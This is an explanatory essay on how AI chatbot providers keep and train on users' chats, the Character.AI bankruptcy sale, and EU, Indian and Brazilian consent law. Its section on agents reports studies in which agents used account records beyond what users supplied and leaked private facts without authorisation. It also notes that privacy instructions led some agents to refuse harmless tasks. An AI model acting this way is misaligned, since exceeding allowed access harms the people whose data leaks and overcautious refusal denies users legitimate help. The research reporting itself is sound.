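ChatGPT chats stay in a user's account until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep it longer for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and detached it from the account. In its European policy, OpenAI explains that it may de-identify chats in this way when a user allows it to improve its models with them, so deleting the chat later may not remove the de-identified copy. Files can also remain after a chat is deleted, because users may have saved them separately.

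Temporary chats are the closest a consumer account comes to an unrecorded conversation. OpenAI does not train on them while they remain temporary, but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had switched the setting on. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, changed this. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. It also keeps feedback on Claude's answers for five years. It does not use deleted conversations in future training.

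Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out and notes that the company may go on processing some content even after a user opts out. Both descriptions have some merit. Anthropic did ask every user, which is more than most companies do, but the new terms allow it to train on the data of anyone who leaves the setting on, and most people don't change such settings.

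*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, Stanford University, 2025) compares the privacy disclosures of the six largest US AI developers, using hand-coded data from 28 documents, including privacy policies, linked sub-policies and help pages. All six developers appeared to train on their users' chats by default. Most offered a way to opt out, but Meta's documents gave no clear route. Important details were often only in the secondary documents, and the researchers needed at least six documents to understand OpenAI's practices alone.

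The researchers worked mainly from California's privacy law and the policies in force in May 2025, updating only Anthropic's. A policy also states what a company reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does. The table uses their findings for the four developers whose terms it dates to May 2025, so those rows may be out of date. European users may also have rights that the American documents leave out. Meta, for example, had to let its European users object.

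| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | How long the company keeps chats | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Late 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | October 2025 |
| Gemini (Google) | Yes, by default | 18 months, which users can change to 3 or 36; three years for chats that human reviewers have read | May 2025 |
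| Copilot (Microsoft) | Yes, unless the user opts out | A limited period for most chats | May 2025 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Yes, with no clear opt-out in the policies | No fixed limit | May 2025 |
| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently yes, according to a notice in the app | No fixed limit | May 2025 |

These defaults seem to conflict with Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to set up their systems to process, by default, only the data necessary for each purpose. This requirement expressly covers how much data they collect and how long they store it. A provider can reply that training is a separate purpose and that it needs the chats for that.

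### Business accounts

Companies that pay for business accounts get better terms without asking. OpenAI does not train on business data by default. Its customer agreements, rather than its European privacy policy, cover the content it processes on behalf of business customers. The employer is typically the controller for this content, and the provider follows its instructions. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long to keep conversations, and some customers who build on OpenAI's models have zero data retention agreements, which means OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

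King and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which businesses have privacy by default and consumers must seek it out. This weakens any claim that chatbots can't work without long retention or training on users' chats, since companies sell businesses versions that use neither. It doesn't prove that training on chats is unnecessary, because business customers benefit from models that consumers' chats helped to improve.

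Employees' chats on a business account may not be private, since OpenAI warns that administrators may be able to read the content. If Karim's friend had asked her question on a work account, his diagnosis would have stayed out of the training data but might have been visible to her employer.

### Why providers keep logs

Providers argue that they need logs to detect misuse. Someone running a scam or seeking instructions for a weapon may spread the work over many conversations that each look harmless, and an investigator who has only today's messages will miss the pattern. OpenAI may keep content from users it has banned, and King and colleagues found that all six developers appeared to retain some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Anthropic also says that chats help it build more accurate detection systems that are less likely to flag innocent conversations.

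The argument justifies keeping some logs for some time, but not keeping everyone's logs for five years. Anthropic's terms suggest as much, since the company keeps ordinary chats for only 30 days when users refuse training. The GDPR would let a provider keep a flagged conversation longer than an ordinary one if it kept the safety log separate from the training data and did not use the log for both safety and training.

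In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output as possible evidence, at the request of The New York Times and other news publishers that are suing the company over copyright. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most customers who used its models through their own software. It applied even to chats that users had deleted. It did not affect Enterprise and Edu accounts or customers with zero data retention, whose chats OpenAI did not store.

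OpenAI objected that the demand conflicted with its promises to users, and in October the parties settled the dispute over preservation. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that from 26 September the company no longer had to preserve deleted chats broadly. It still had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and it had to preserve future output from certain accounts agreed by the parties. OpenAI said in October that the retained data came from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it would not go to the newspaper "at this time".

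The order put OpenAI in a difficult legal position with its European users. The GDPR's legal obligation ground covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American order does not count. OpenAI could have argued that it had a legitimate interest in meeting its obligations as a party to the lawsuit, and the right to erasure has an exception for legal claims. On its own page, OpenAI answered the question of whether the order broke the GDPR by saying only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The October deal removed the European chats from the dispute without anyone deciding that question.

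The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. Providers of these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

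Under the EU AI Act, a system that a hospital uses to decide which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk, while an ordinary chatbot that explains multiple sclerosis to a worried friend is not. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help people trace risks and monitor the system. These logs may well contain health data, but they need not include the full text of every exchange, which reduces the conflict with data minimisation. A hospital could record which version of the system ran, when, what it recommended and who overruled it, under a patient code rather than a name.

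### Character.AI's users in a bankruptcy sale

Logs that a company keeps for good reasons can end up with another company. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and put its business up for auction. Its most valuable assets were its app, its models and its users, whose chat histories came with them.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract Character.AI signed on 16 November with the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The contract required a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and minors lapsed when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after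 that.

On 24 November, attorneys general objected to Character.AI's planned sale of user data. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, counts 41 states and the District of Columbia, governed by both parties. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the Californian attorney general's account, in which the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or physicians. The attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the only disclosed bidder was formed a day before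 the company picked it.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s would move. The sale still needed the court's approval, at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

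The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose their chat histories. Excluding minors also answers the most serious part of the objection, though a child who gave a false birth date may still count as an adult. But the users whose chats are moving chose Character.AI, and a court is to decide whether another company may receive their conversations without asking them.

The GDPR would not necessarily require fresh consent when a bankrupt AI company sells its users' chats. A buyer that runs the same service for the same purpose could argue that its use of the data is compatible with the original one, although it would need its own legal ground and would have to tell users who it was. Purpose limitation would be an obstacle to using the chats for anything else. OpenAI's European policy provides that personal data may pass to a successor in a bankruptcy "along with other assets".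 Short retention protects users more dependably than a promise not to sell, because a bankrupt company cannot transfer chats it has deleted.

### Removing details before the provider sees them

Users can protect themselves and their friends by typing less. The question about multiple sclerosis would get much the same answer without Karim's name or his school. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tried to measure how much people could leave out in general.

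The researchers took 533 prompts containing personal details. 315 came from two collections of real chatbot conversations, and the rest were medical and legal exam questions. A program could keep each detail, such as a name, place or employer, make it vaguer ("a city in the US" for New York), or replace it with a placeholder. It started with the most heavily stripped version of the prompt and restored details step by step until the model's answer was good enough. For the real conversations, the program put the original details back into the answer, and another model judged whether it was as good as the answer to the full prompt. For the exam questions, the answer had to be correct.

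On the real conversations, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%. The smallest of the nine models, with half a billion parameters, could do without only 19.3%. When the researchers had other models guess the missing details from the remaining text, they recovered fewer than 8% of the deleted details and up to 15% of the vaguer ones. So deleting a detail protects people better than making it vaguer, and GPT-5 can usually do without it.

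The figures have limits. The researchers chose English prompts with a clear task and several kinds of personal detail, so there was more to remove than in an average chat. A model also judged the quality of the open-ended answers, and people may judge them more strictly. Most importantly, the program has to send the full prompt to get an answer for comparison, so it can only measure afterwards how much users could have left out.

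The researchers therefore had the models predict which details a prompt needed. The models did this badly, mostly keeping more than necessary and tending to make a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it. On this evidence, a chatbot that offers to strip personal details from a message would remove too little, though it would still catch a good deal. Replacing names and addresses with placeholders would have hidden Karim's identity without any prediction.

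If the provider strips the message after receiving it, it has already collected the data, and users must trust it to discard the original. A small model on the user's phone could strip the message first, as the researchers suggest. The provider might then hold a description of an illness that it could not link to Karim, and under the CJEU's 2025 ruling on coded records, that description might not be personal data about him in the provider's hands. But the message would still be linked to the user's account, and someone who knows the user may be able to guess who the friend is.

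Running the whole chatbot on the user's device avoids the problem. In the experiment, small models needed more of the details to answer well, but on the device those details don't have to be sent anywhere. The answers are weaker, though, and people with a medical question may reasonably prefer better ones.

### Limiting what an agent can read

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, for instance by reading a mailbox or filling in forms in a browser. A person who types a prompt decides what to disclose, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox can read every message in it, including those from people who have never heard of the service. It may also pass some of their contents on to a website.

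In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents use only the information a task requires. They built working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site for software developers, and wrote 246 tasks with fictional data. Each task came with a conversation or document that mixed useful information with private facts the task did not need. In one task, the agent had to comment on a piece of code, and the chat it worked from also mentioned a colleague's coming absence. Mentioning the absence in the comment counted as a leak.

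Without special instructions, the agents leaked private facts in 12% to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. In 162 of the 246 tasks at least one model leaked something, most often when it had to write a long text such as a forum post. When the agents received worked examples and instructions on which kinds of information were sensitive, the number of tasks with a leak fell to 73. They also completed slightly fewer tasks, partly because they refused some harmless ones.

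Models' answers to questions about privacy poorly predicted their behaviour. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether it could share a fact, it answered correctly 89% of the time, but it leaked information in almost half of the tasks it carried out. The test used models from 2024. Later models are far more capable, but more capable agents may also be better at finding information that their users did not mean to give them.

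*GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) supports that worry. It tested three agent systems with six newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical forms. The user supplied only what the task needed, as data minimisation recommends, but the agent could also reach more sensitive sources, such as account records. When a web form asked for something the user had not supplied, the agents often looked for it there instead of leaving the field blank. They disclosed data without authorisation at an average rate of about 37%, including details of relatives, travelling companions and people named as references.

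When told to use only authorised sources, the agents completed only 30% of their tasks, and disclosure still occurred in 77% of those. A separate check just before submission, which removed anything outside the user's authorisation, stopped over 96% of the disclosures without lowering the success rate further.

A user who gives an agent little information but leaves the mailbox and accounts open has minimised very little. Limiting access requires technical measures, such as giving the agent a single email thread or a browser profile that isn't logged in to anything. Checking data before the agent submits it helps when a website asks for too much, but by then the model has already read the extra records. If the provider logs what the model reads, those records are in its log along with the task.

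## The case for keeping the rules and requiring opt-in

AI companies mostly rely on legitimate interest to train on people's posts and chats, and require anyone who objects to opt out. European privacy and consumer groups oppose this but disagree about what should replace it.

noyb, the group Schrems founded, wants Meta to ask its users and to train only on the data of those who say yes. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), a federation of more than 40 national consumer groups, wants a broader rule. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), it recommends that the law should not let companies rely on legitimate interest for AI systems at all. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, does not itself call for opt-in. It argues in its *Assessment of the first draft*, from March 2026, that the GDPR's existing grounds are flexible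 enough when companies apply them correctly.

All three reject a new article in the Digital Omnibus that would name legitimate interest as a ground for developing and running AI. The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus* that this is only a negotiating position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027.

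### Data protection as a right

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary EU legislation, gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. The campaigners conclude that companies must justify using people's data, without people having to justify a refusal. Schrems calls the member states' text a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026) because he thinks AI companies' profits would typically override this right.

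The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives campaigners for opt-in a good argument against a permission that skips the balancing test, but a much weaker one for making consent compulsory. Under Article 52, any limit on the right to data protection must be necessary and proportionate. But Article 8 allows processing on the basis of consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law", so a legislature may choose a different ground.

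noyb fills the gap with an argument about what legitimate interest is for. A thief will not consent to a bank's security camera, yet the bank has good reason to film him. The ground exists for cases like this, in which asking would defeat the purpose. Meta's users are not thieves, and asking them would defeat nothing except perhaps Meta's hope of getting everyone's data.

Schrems adds that the CJEU has already ruled out legitimate interest for Meta's personalised advertising, and asks how Meta could rely on it for AI training. But unlike personalised advertising, training does not need a profile of each person, so a court could reasonably find it less intrusive for each individual. The Cologne court let Meta go ahead with training after a summary examination.

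### People who posted years ago

Someone who wrote on a friend's Facebook page in 2009 could not have expected a company to train a language model on the message. noyb objects that the member states' text would cover such old data, including chats, as well as data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. BEUC similarly argues that consumers find it very hard to anticipate later uses of their data when they agree to its collection.

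The EDPB partly supports them. It does not assume that people always expect scraping, and it links the awareness they may now have to recent developments in generative AI. That awareness is weak evidence of what people expected in 2009.

EDRi approaches the same problem through purpose limitation. Companies increasingly treat training as a purpose of its own, but EDRi argues that its purpose depends on what the finished system is for. On this view, a company cannot give "training" as its whole purpose, and must compare why it collected the data with what the model will do. Training a general-purpose assistant on people's holiday photographs is hard to justify under this test. The argument is weaker against chatbot providers, who can answer that they use people's questions to improve the same chatbot those people were using.

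BEUC's point about foresight is also a problem for consent. If people cannot anticipate later uses, their agreement to those uses is not well informed. A request sent today could mention AI, but consent under the GDPR must also be specific. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot say what people will use it for, and none of the three groups explains how a request could be specific enough. noyb comes closest by suggesting that Meta set out the conditions of training, such as anonymisation, and predicting that people would then be likely to agree.

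### Asking the people a company can reach

Meta can ask its users for consent whenever they open the app. noyb estimates that Meta has about 400 million monthly users in Europe, and that consent from 10% of them, or about 40 million people, would be enough for a model to learn European languages.

noyb offers no experiment to support the figure. It sounds plausible for German or Spanish, for which 40 million people's posts would be only part of a very large supply of text. It is harder to judge for Maltese or Estonian, where a tenth of the users is a small group, and those who agree may write differently from those who refuse. Meta told the Cologne court that it needed European posts to adapt its AI to regional customs, and a sample of volunteers might or might not capture these.

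noyb also observes that OpenAI and the French company Mistral have no access to social media data and had still built better models than Meta by May 2025. This is a strong argument against Meta's claim that it needs everybody's posts from the past 20 years. It does not show that developers can manage with consent alone, because OpenAI trains on scraped web pages and, unless users opt out, on their chats.

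Noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025, and the company replied that it was "fully compliant with EU data protection rules", according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). Taylor Wessing explains that German consumer associations agreed with noyb that Meta needed opt-in consent.

### Who has to act under an opt-out

To use an opt-out, a person must hear about the training, understand it, find the form and send it in time. BEUC considers the forms complicated enough to deter people from objecting. noyb complains that Meta honoured only objections made before training began, a deadline that Article 21 does not contain. Meta also released models that anyone could download, so it could hardly recall or update the copies if somebody objected later.

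noyb is just as critical of the regulators. Many data protection authorities, it says, responded to Meta's plan by telling people to opt out urgently, which made the users responsible for a problem that Meta had created.

The best argument for opt-in is that it makes the company, which knows most about the training, responsible for explaining it. The company may not treat silence as permission, so it has to explain the training well enough to get an answer. This argument does not depend on people reading notices carefully, since the data of anyone who ignores the request stays out.

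### Who gains from a general permission

A law that lets companies train AI on any data they hold would most benefit the companies with the most data. noyb names Google, Meta and Microsoft, and argues that most European firms have neither comparable data nor the capital to compete. Data that European companies keep on foreign platforms might also flow to American or Chinese providers. BEUC (2025) warned in a letter that consumers would give up their data for services they also pay for.

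The competition argument also counts against opt-in. Only a company with many users can ask many people for consent, and even if just 10% of Meta's users agreed, no European startup could match the resulting collection. A startup that scrapes the web has no users to ask. Opt-in would shrink the largest platforms' absolute advantage, but it could increase their relative lead over rivals with no users.

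### Where the data protection authorities stand

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus in February 2026. They agree with the campaigners that the GDPR needs no special article on AI, but for a different reason. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns that such an article would create a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. The authorities find it unnecessary because companies can already use legitimate interest "in some cases" (EDPB, *Digital Omnibus*). noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomes the opinion, but concedes that it does not strictly oppose AI training based on legitimate interest.

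If legislators keep the article, the authorities want it to refer expressly to the three steps of the legitimate interest test and to define what "operation" of an AI system means, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. They also want a stronger right to object, and want companies to explain it to people early on. PPC Land (2026) reports that they suggested adding to Article 21 the unconditional right to object, which the Commission had mentioned only in the recitals. This would make opting out easier but would not require opt-in.

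The authorities disagree with BEUC over special category data. They welcome an exception for sensitive data that developers collect incidentally, provided that deleting it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort and that safeguards apply throughout the system's life. BEUC wants no exception because it fears that insurers and banks could use AI systems containing such data to set prices or judge creditworthiness. Its concern is reasonable, but keeping the strict ban would leave unsolved the problem of scrapers collecting sensitive data by accident.

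Some regulators also want more legislation. After the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models, Germany's deputy federal data protection commissioner, Andreas Hartl, asked for the clearest possible legal rules on when companies may process training data, according to heise online's *EU data protection directive on AI*.

### Nobody can ask everyone on the web

If consent were the only legal basis for using personal data, a developer that scrapes the web would have to leave out every passage about an identifiable living person who had not agreed. Privacy International, a British campaign group, told the EDPB in 2024 that companies had trained GPT, Gemini and Claude "without sufficient legal basis", so the dispute concerns many people besides Meta's users.

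Supporters of opt-in can reply that companies should ask for consent where they can, and license or filter the rest of the data. Asking works fairly well for a platform's own users, but it does not cover the friend in a photograph or the relative mentioned in a chat. It also creates an incentive to scrape, because Meta would need consent to train on a public Instagram post, while a rival that scraped the same post could try to rely on legitimate interest. Opt-in would be effective only if regulators also kept scrapers off platforms that refuse them, as the EDPB's draft guidelines recommend.

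Licensing gives a developer permission from whoever controls the material, who is often not the person it describes. A newspaper that licenses its archive cannot consent for the people in its court reports, and a forum can sell access to its users' posts without asking each of them. The developer would still need its own legal ground under the GDPR.

Filters will always miss some personal data, so anyone who wants models trained on the open web has to keep legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing the data that filters miss. EDRi's position allows this, but BEUC's does not.

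A general consent rule would also let people veto the use of accurate information about their public conduct. A minister could refuse to let a developer train on reports of a scandal, whereas the balancing test can take the public's interest in that information into account.

### India's consent-centred law

India's data protection law relies more on consent than the GDPR does. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023, allows processing only with consent or for a closed list of "certain legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, legal duties and some employment purposes. The list has no general ground like the GDPR's legitimate interest.

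The Act also builds data minimisation into consent. In its example, a telemedicine app asks a patient for permission to process her data for the service and to read her phone's contact list. Although she agrees to both, her consent covers only the data needed for telemedicine, not her contacts. Under this rule, an AI company could not use a broad tick-box to collect more than its stated purpose needs, though it could still state a broad purpose.

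For scraped data, however, the Act can protect people less than the GDPR does. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. The Act's example is a woman who makes her personal data public on social media while blogging her views. Under the Act, a developer may copy that data without her consent, without a balancing test and without offering an opt-out. If a friend posted the same details about her, the Act would apply, but a developer running a crawler could hardly tell the two cases apart.

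The Act is also lenient about older data. A company that obtained consent before the law took effect must send a notice as soon as reasonably practicable, but may keep processing the data until the person withdraws consent. For people who agreed years ago, this works like an opt-out, although the company may use their data only for what they originally agreed to.

Most of these duties had not taken effect when the government published its timetable in November 2025. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce the Act, took effect at once, but companies have until May 2027 to comply with the main consent rules. The design of India's law can therefore be compared with the GDPR's, but there is no enforcement record to judge it by.

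### Brazil's suspension of Meta's AI training

Brazil's General Data Protection Law resembles the GDPR and allows legitimate interest as a ground for processing ordinary personal data, but not sensitive data. In June 2024 Meta's new privacy policy took effect, allowing the company to train its AI on Brazilians' public posts unless they opted out. On 2 July the national data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it failed to comply.

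The ANPD's preliminary findings closely matched the European campaigners' complaints. The regulator considered legitimate interest unsuitable where the posts could contain sensitive data, and found that Meta had not explained the change clearly and had made objecting too difficult. It also objected to the use of children's and teenagers' data without adequate safeguards. Meta responded by suspending some of its generative AI features in Brazil.

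On 30 August the authority lifted the suspension after accepting a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, and to provide a simpler objection form that people without accounts could use too. It also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority finished examining the question.

Meta could therefore still train on the public posts of adults who did not object. The ANPD could have held that Meta's interest failed the balancing test, which would have left consent as the only realistic legal ground. Instead, with the training already stopped and Meta under pressure to restart it, the authority accepted an improved opt-out.

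## The case for a wider permission for AI

The European Commission, most EU member states and much of the technology industry want the GDPR to state that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest. They argue that companies cannot tell what the current rules allow, that national authorities interpret them differently, and that Europe loses products and investment as a result. They add that developers cannot ask everyone whose data is on the web for consent, and the EDPB agrees with them on this point.

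The Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The member states dropped it and then restored it, and in early December 2026 it was still only a proposal.

### What supporters find wrong with the present rules

Meta's training plan is probably the best example for supporters of a wider permission. Training began eleven months after Meta announced the plan, while the Irish authority consulted other European regulators. The law did not change during the delay, and Meta relied on legitimate interest throughout. A startup might not have survived the wait. But the delay also gave users some protection, since Meta used the time to add safeguards.

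EAIF (2026), an industry group, argued in March that legal uncertainty had directly influenced European AI companies' decisions to train models outside the EU, with no benefit to the people whose data was used. This may well describe what companies do, but training abroad is a doubtful way around the GDPR. Article 3 covers processing in the context of a company's EU establishment wherever the processing takes place, so a French company that rents computers in Virginia is still bound by the regulation.

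Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped the EU's simplification drive, said in a September 2025 speech that uncertainty over the use of public web data causes costly delays in training AI, and that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. The 20% figure comes from a study of cloud computing, discussed below, that did not cover AI training.

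The Commission says the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The package also covers cookies, the reporting of security incidents and access to industrial data, so the figure does not show what a permission for AI would be worth. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026, netzpolitik.org) reports that the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment.

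### The Commission's proposal and the authorities' reply

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. The AI provisions were a new Article 88c and an extra exception, in Article 9(2)(k), to the ban on processing special category data.

Article 88c was meant to clarify when a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use AI systems and models. A note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes the article's open list of safeguards, including greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. The Article 9 exception would let developers continue when some special category data remain in a training set or model despite their efforts to keep them out.

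The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in their joint opinion of 11 February 2026 that a special article on AI was unnecessary. The news service Agence Europe later reported that they supported the article, provided that it came with safeguards. The two accounts are compatible because the authorities did not dispute that legitimate interest could cover some AI training, and questioned only whether the law had to repeat it.

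*Digital omnibus* (2026), a statement by the digital industry's trade association DIGITALEUROPE, welcomed the proposal as a first step but called it largely an administrative clean-up. The association said the proposal left mostly intact the rules that determine whether companies can build AI businesses in Europe.

### The member states drop the article

Several governments objected to a rule for one technology. In written comments included in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia argued that a special exception for AI would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and could fragment the law. The GDPR applies to paper filing cabinets and neural networks alike. Article 88c would expressly permit a company to train a neural network on customer records, but would not give the same permission for a conventional statistical analysis of those records.

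The member states explicitly rejected Article 88c in their second compromise text, dated 15 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Agence Europe noted that the governments had thereby taken a stricter position than the data protection authorities.

The Council of the EU left more room for a wider permission than the headline suggested. Its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of 22 June, moved much of the substance into the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. According to one recital, companies may, "where appropriate", develop and deploy AI on the basis of legitimate interest, unless people's rights override it or another law requires consent. Recitals can guide judges, but they cannot create a permission that the articles lack.

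Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to reform, complained that the compromise left the remaining reforms to recitals and EDPB guidance while widening the EDPB's own mandate. That is a fair objection from companies that regard the authorities' caution as the problem, but guidance from a single board would be an improvement for companies that mainly want one answer instead of twenty-seven national ones. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, more bluntly described the package as a step in completely the wrong direction.

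### The article returns as Article 88bis

Ireland took over the Council's rotating presidency in July, and in September a leaked draft restored the article as 88bis. noyb's *KI* (2026) pointed out that Ireland is the EU home of nearly all the American and Chinese AI companies. This hints at a motive, but a presidency can only propose a text, and the other governments had to support it. The European teachers' unions also objected in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), fearing that technology companies would train AI on data about pupils and teachers.

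The governments were still divided in early October. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real data, which they would then have to anonymise. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia opposed the article as a breach of technological neutrality. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the package. Germany pressed hardest, proposing to exempt certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR entirely, which even some of its allies did not support. The presidency added a reference to the right to object at the request of some countries.

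The member states' ambassadors discussed the text on 7 October without adopting it. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that they agreed a revised version on 21 October, after the presidency had strengthened the protection of trade secrets. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the measures would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation.

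### How Germany voted

Accounts of Germany's position appear to conflict. noyb reported that the Council approved the text with Germany's support, while Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

Most likely, noyb was describing Germany's attitude to the AI article and Rudl its vote on the whole package. Germany applauded the AI article in September, by noyb's account, and even proposed restricting people's rights to information, correction and deletion against AI companies. According to Rudl, Germany voted as it did because it wanted an impact assessment beforehand and disliked part of the cookie rules. Cornelißen adds that it considered the protection of trade secrets too weak. So the German vote is no evidence that Germany opposes a permission for AI. Estonia did object to the AI article, although neither report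 says whether this decided its vote.

### What Article 88bis would change

Developers such as Meta already rely on legitimate interest, and the Cologne court has provisionally accepted it. According to Cornelißen, the new article would allow a company to process personal data on this ground when it develops or operates an AI system or model. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of legitimate interest. The Council also wants all processing for AI to be subject to safeguards and the right to object, whichever legal ground a company uses.

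noyb reads the article very differently. In its view, the law would automatically presume that an AI company's interest prevails over people's rights, so that companies could do almost anything "in the context of AI". It considers the safeguards empty because the articles they refer to apply already.

On the first point noyb overstates its case. Under the recitals in the June draft, a company would still have to meet every other condition of legitimate interest and comply with the rest of the GDPR. If a company scraped a children's forum and cited Article 88bis in answer to a complaint, it would also have to show that it needed the data and that the children's rights did not outweigh its interest.

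The article could still influence close cases. Under the June recitals, companies would be expected to consider whether their interest benefits the person and society, for instance by making a model's output accurate and safe. Almost any developer can describe its work this way. A judge might also suppose that legislators who singled out AI meant to favour it. noyb is right that the article's scope is wide, since an insurer running old customer files through a new AI tool could count as operating an AI system.

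The safeguards add slightly more protection than noyb acknowledges. If Cornelißen's reading is correct, people could also object when a company relies on a contract as its legal basis for training on their data, which Article 21 does not allow today. This would rarely matter, because most developers rely on legitimate interest, which already lets people object.

The Council's version is weaker than the Commission's in one respect. The Commission listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards, while the Council's article refers to the ordinary right in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation. A Facebook user who simply dislikes the idea of her posts training a model would have a secure right to refuse only under the Commission's version. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that the right to object becomes largely theoretical after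 training.

The same commentary concludes that the Commission's article "clarifies, but it does not transform". EAIF made a similar point in defending the article, stressing that it created no exception to the GDPR and kept the balancing test mandatory. But if the test stays the same, so does most of the uncertainty that supporters complain about, because few people doubted that a developer could have a legitimate interest. The disputes are about whether a developer needs a whole collection of web pages, and whether people who posted years ago would expect their posts to be used for training. Article 88bis settles neither question, so the authorities in Hamburg and Dublin could both apply it faithfully and still disagree about Meta.

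Lokke Moerel, a company lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, also criticised the Commission's original AI proposals, writing that they "miss the mark and create more issues than they simplify", according to White.

### Leftover sensitive data and coded data

The exception for special category data would change the law more than Article 88bis would, because legitimate interest has never lifted the ban on processing such data. At present, a developer whose crawler collects posts about people's illnesses can only hope that regulators will extend the court ruling on search engines to AI training. Under the exception, the developer would not have to rely on that ruling.

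The June draft sets conditions similar to those in the EDPB's scraping guidelines. The developer may hold sensitive data only incidentally, must filter them out during collection, and must remove any it finds later. If removal is technically impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because the developer would have to re-engineer the model, it must instead stop the data from appearing in the model's output or reaching anyone else, and must document its assessment. According to Cornelißen, the text agreed in October keeps these main features.

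These conditions are strict before training and looser afterwards. A developer that discovers medical histories in its training files must delete them, but if the model has memorised them, filtering them out of its output may be enough. The data then remain in the model, and the people concerned have to trust the filter.

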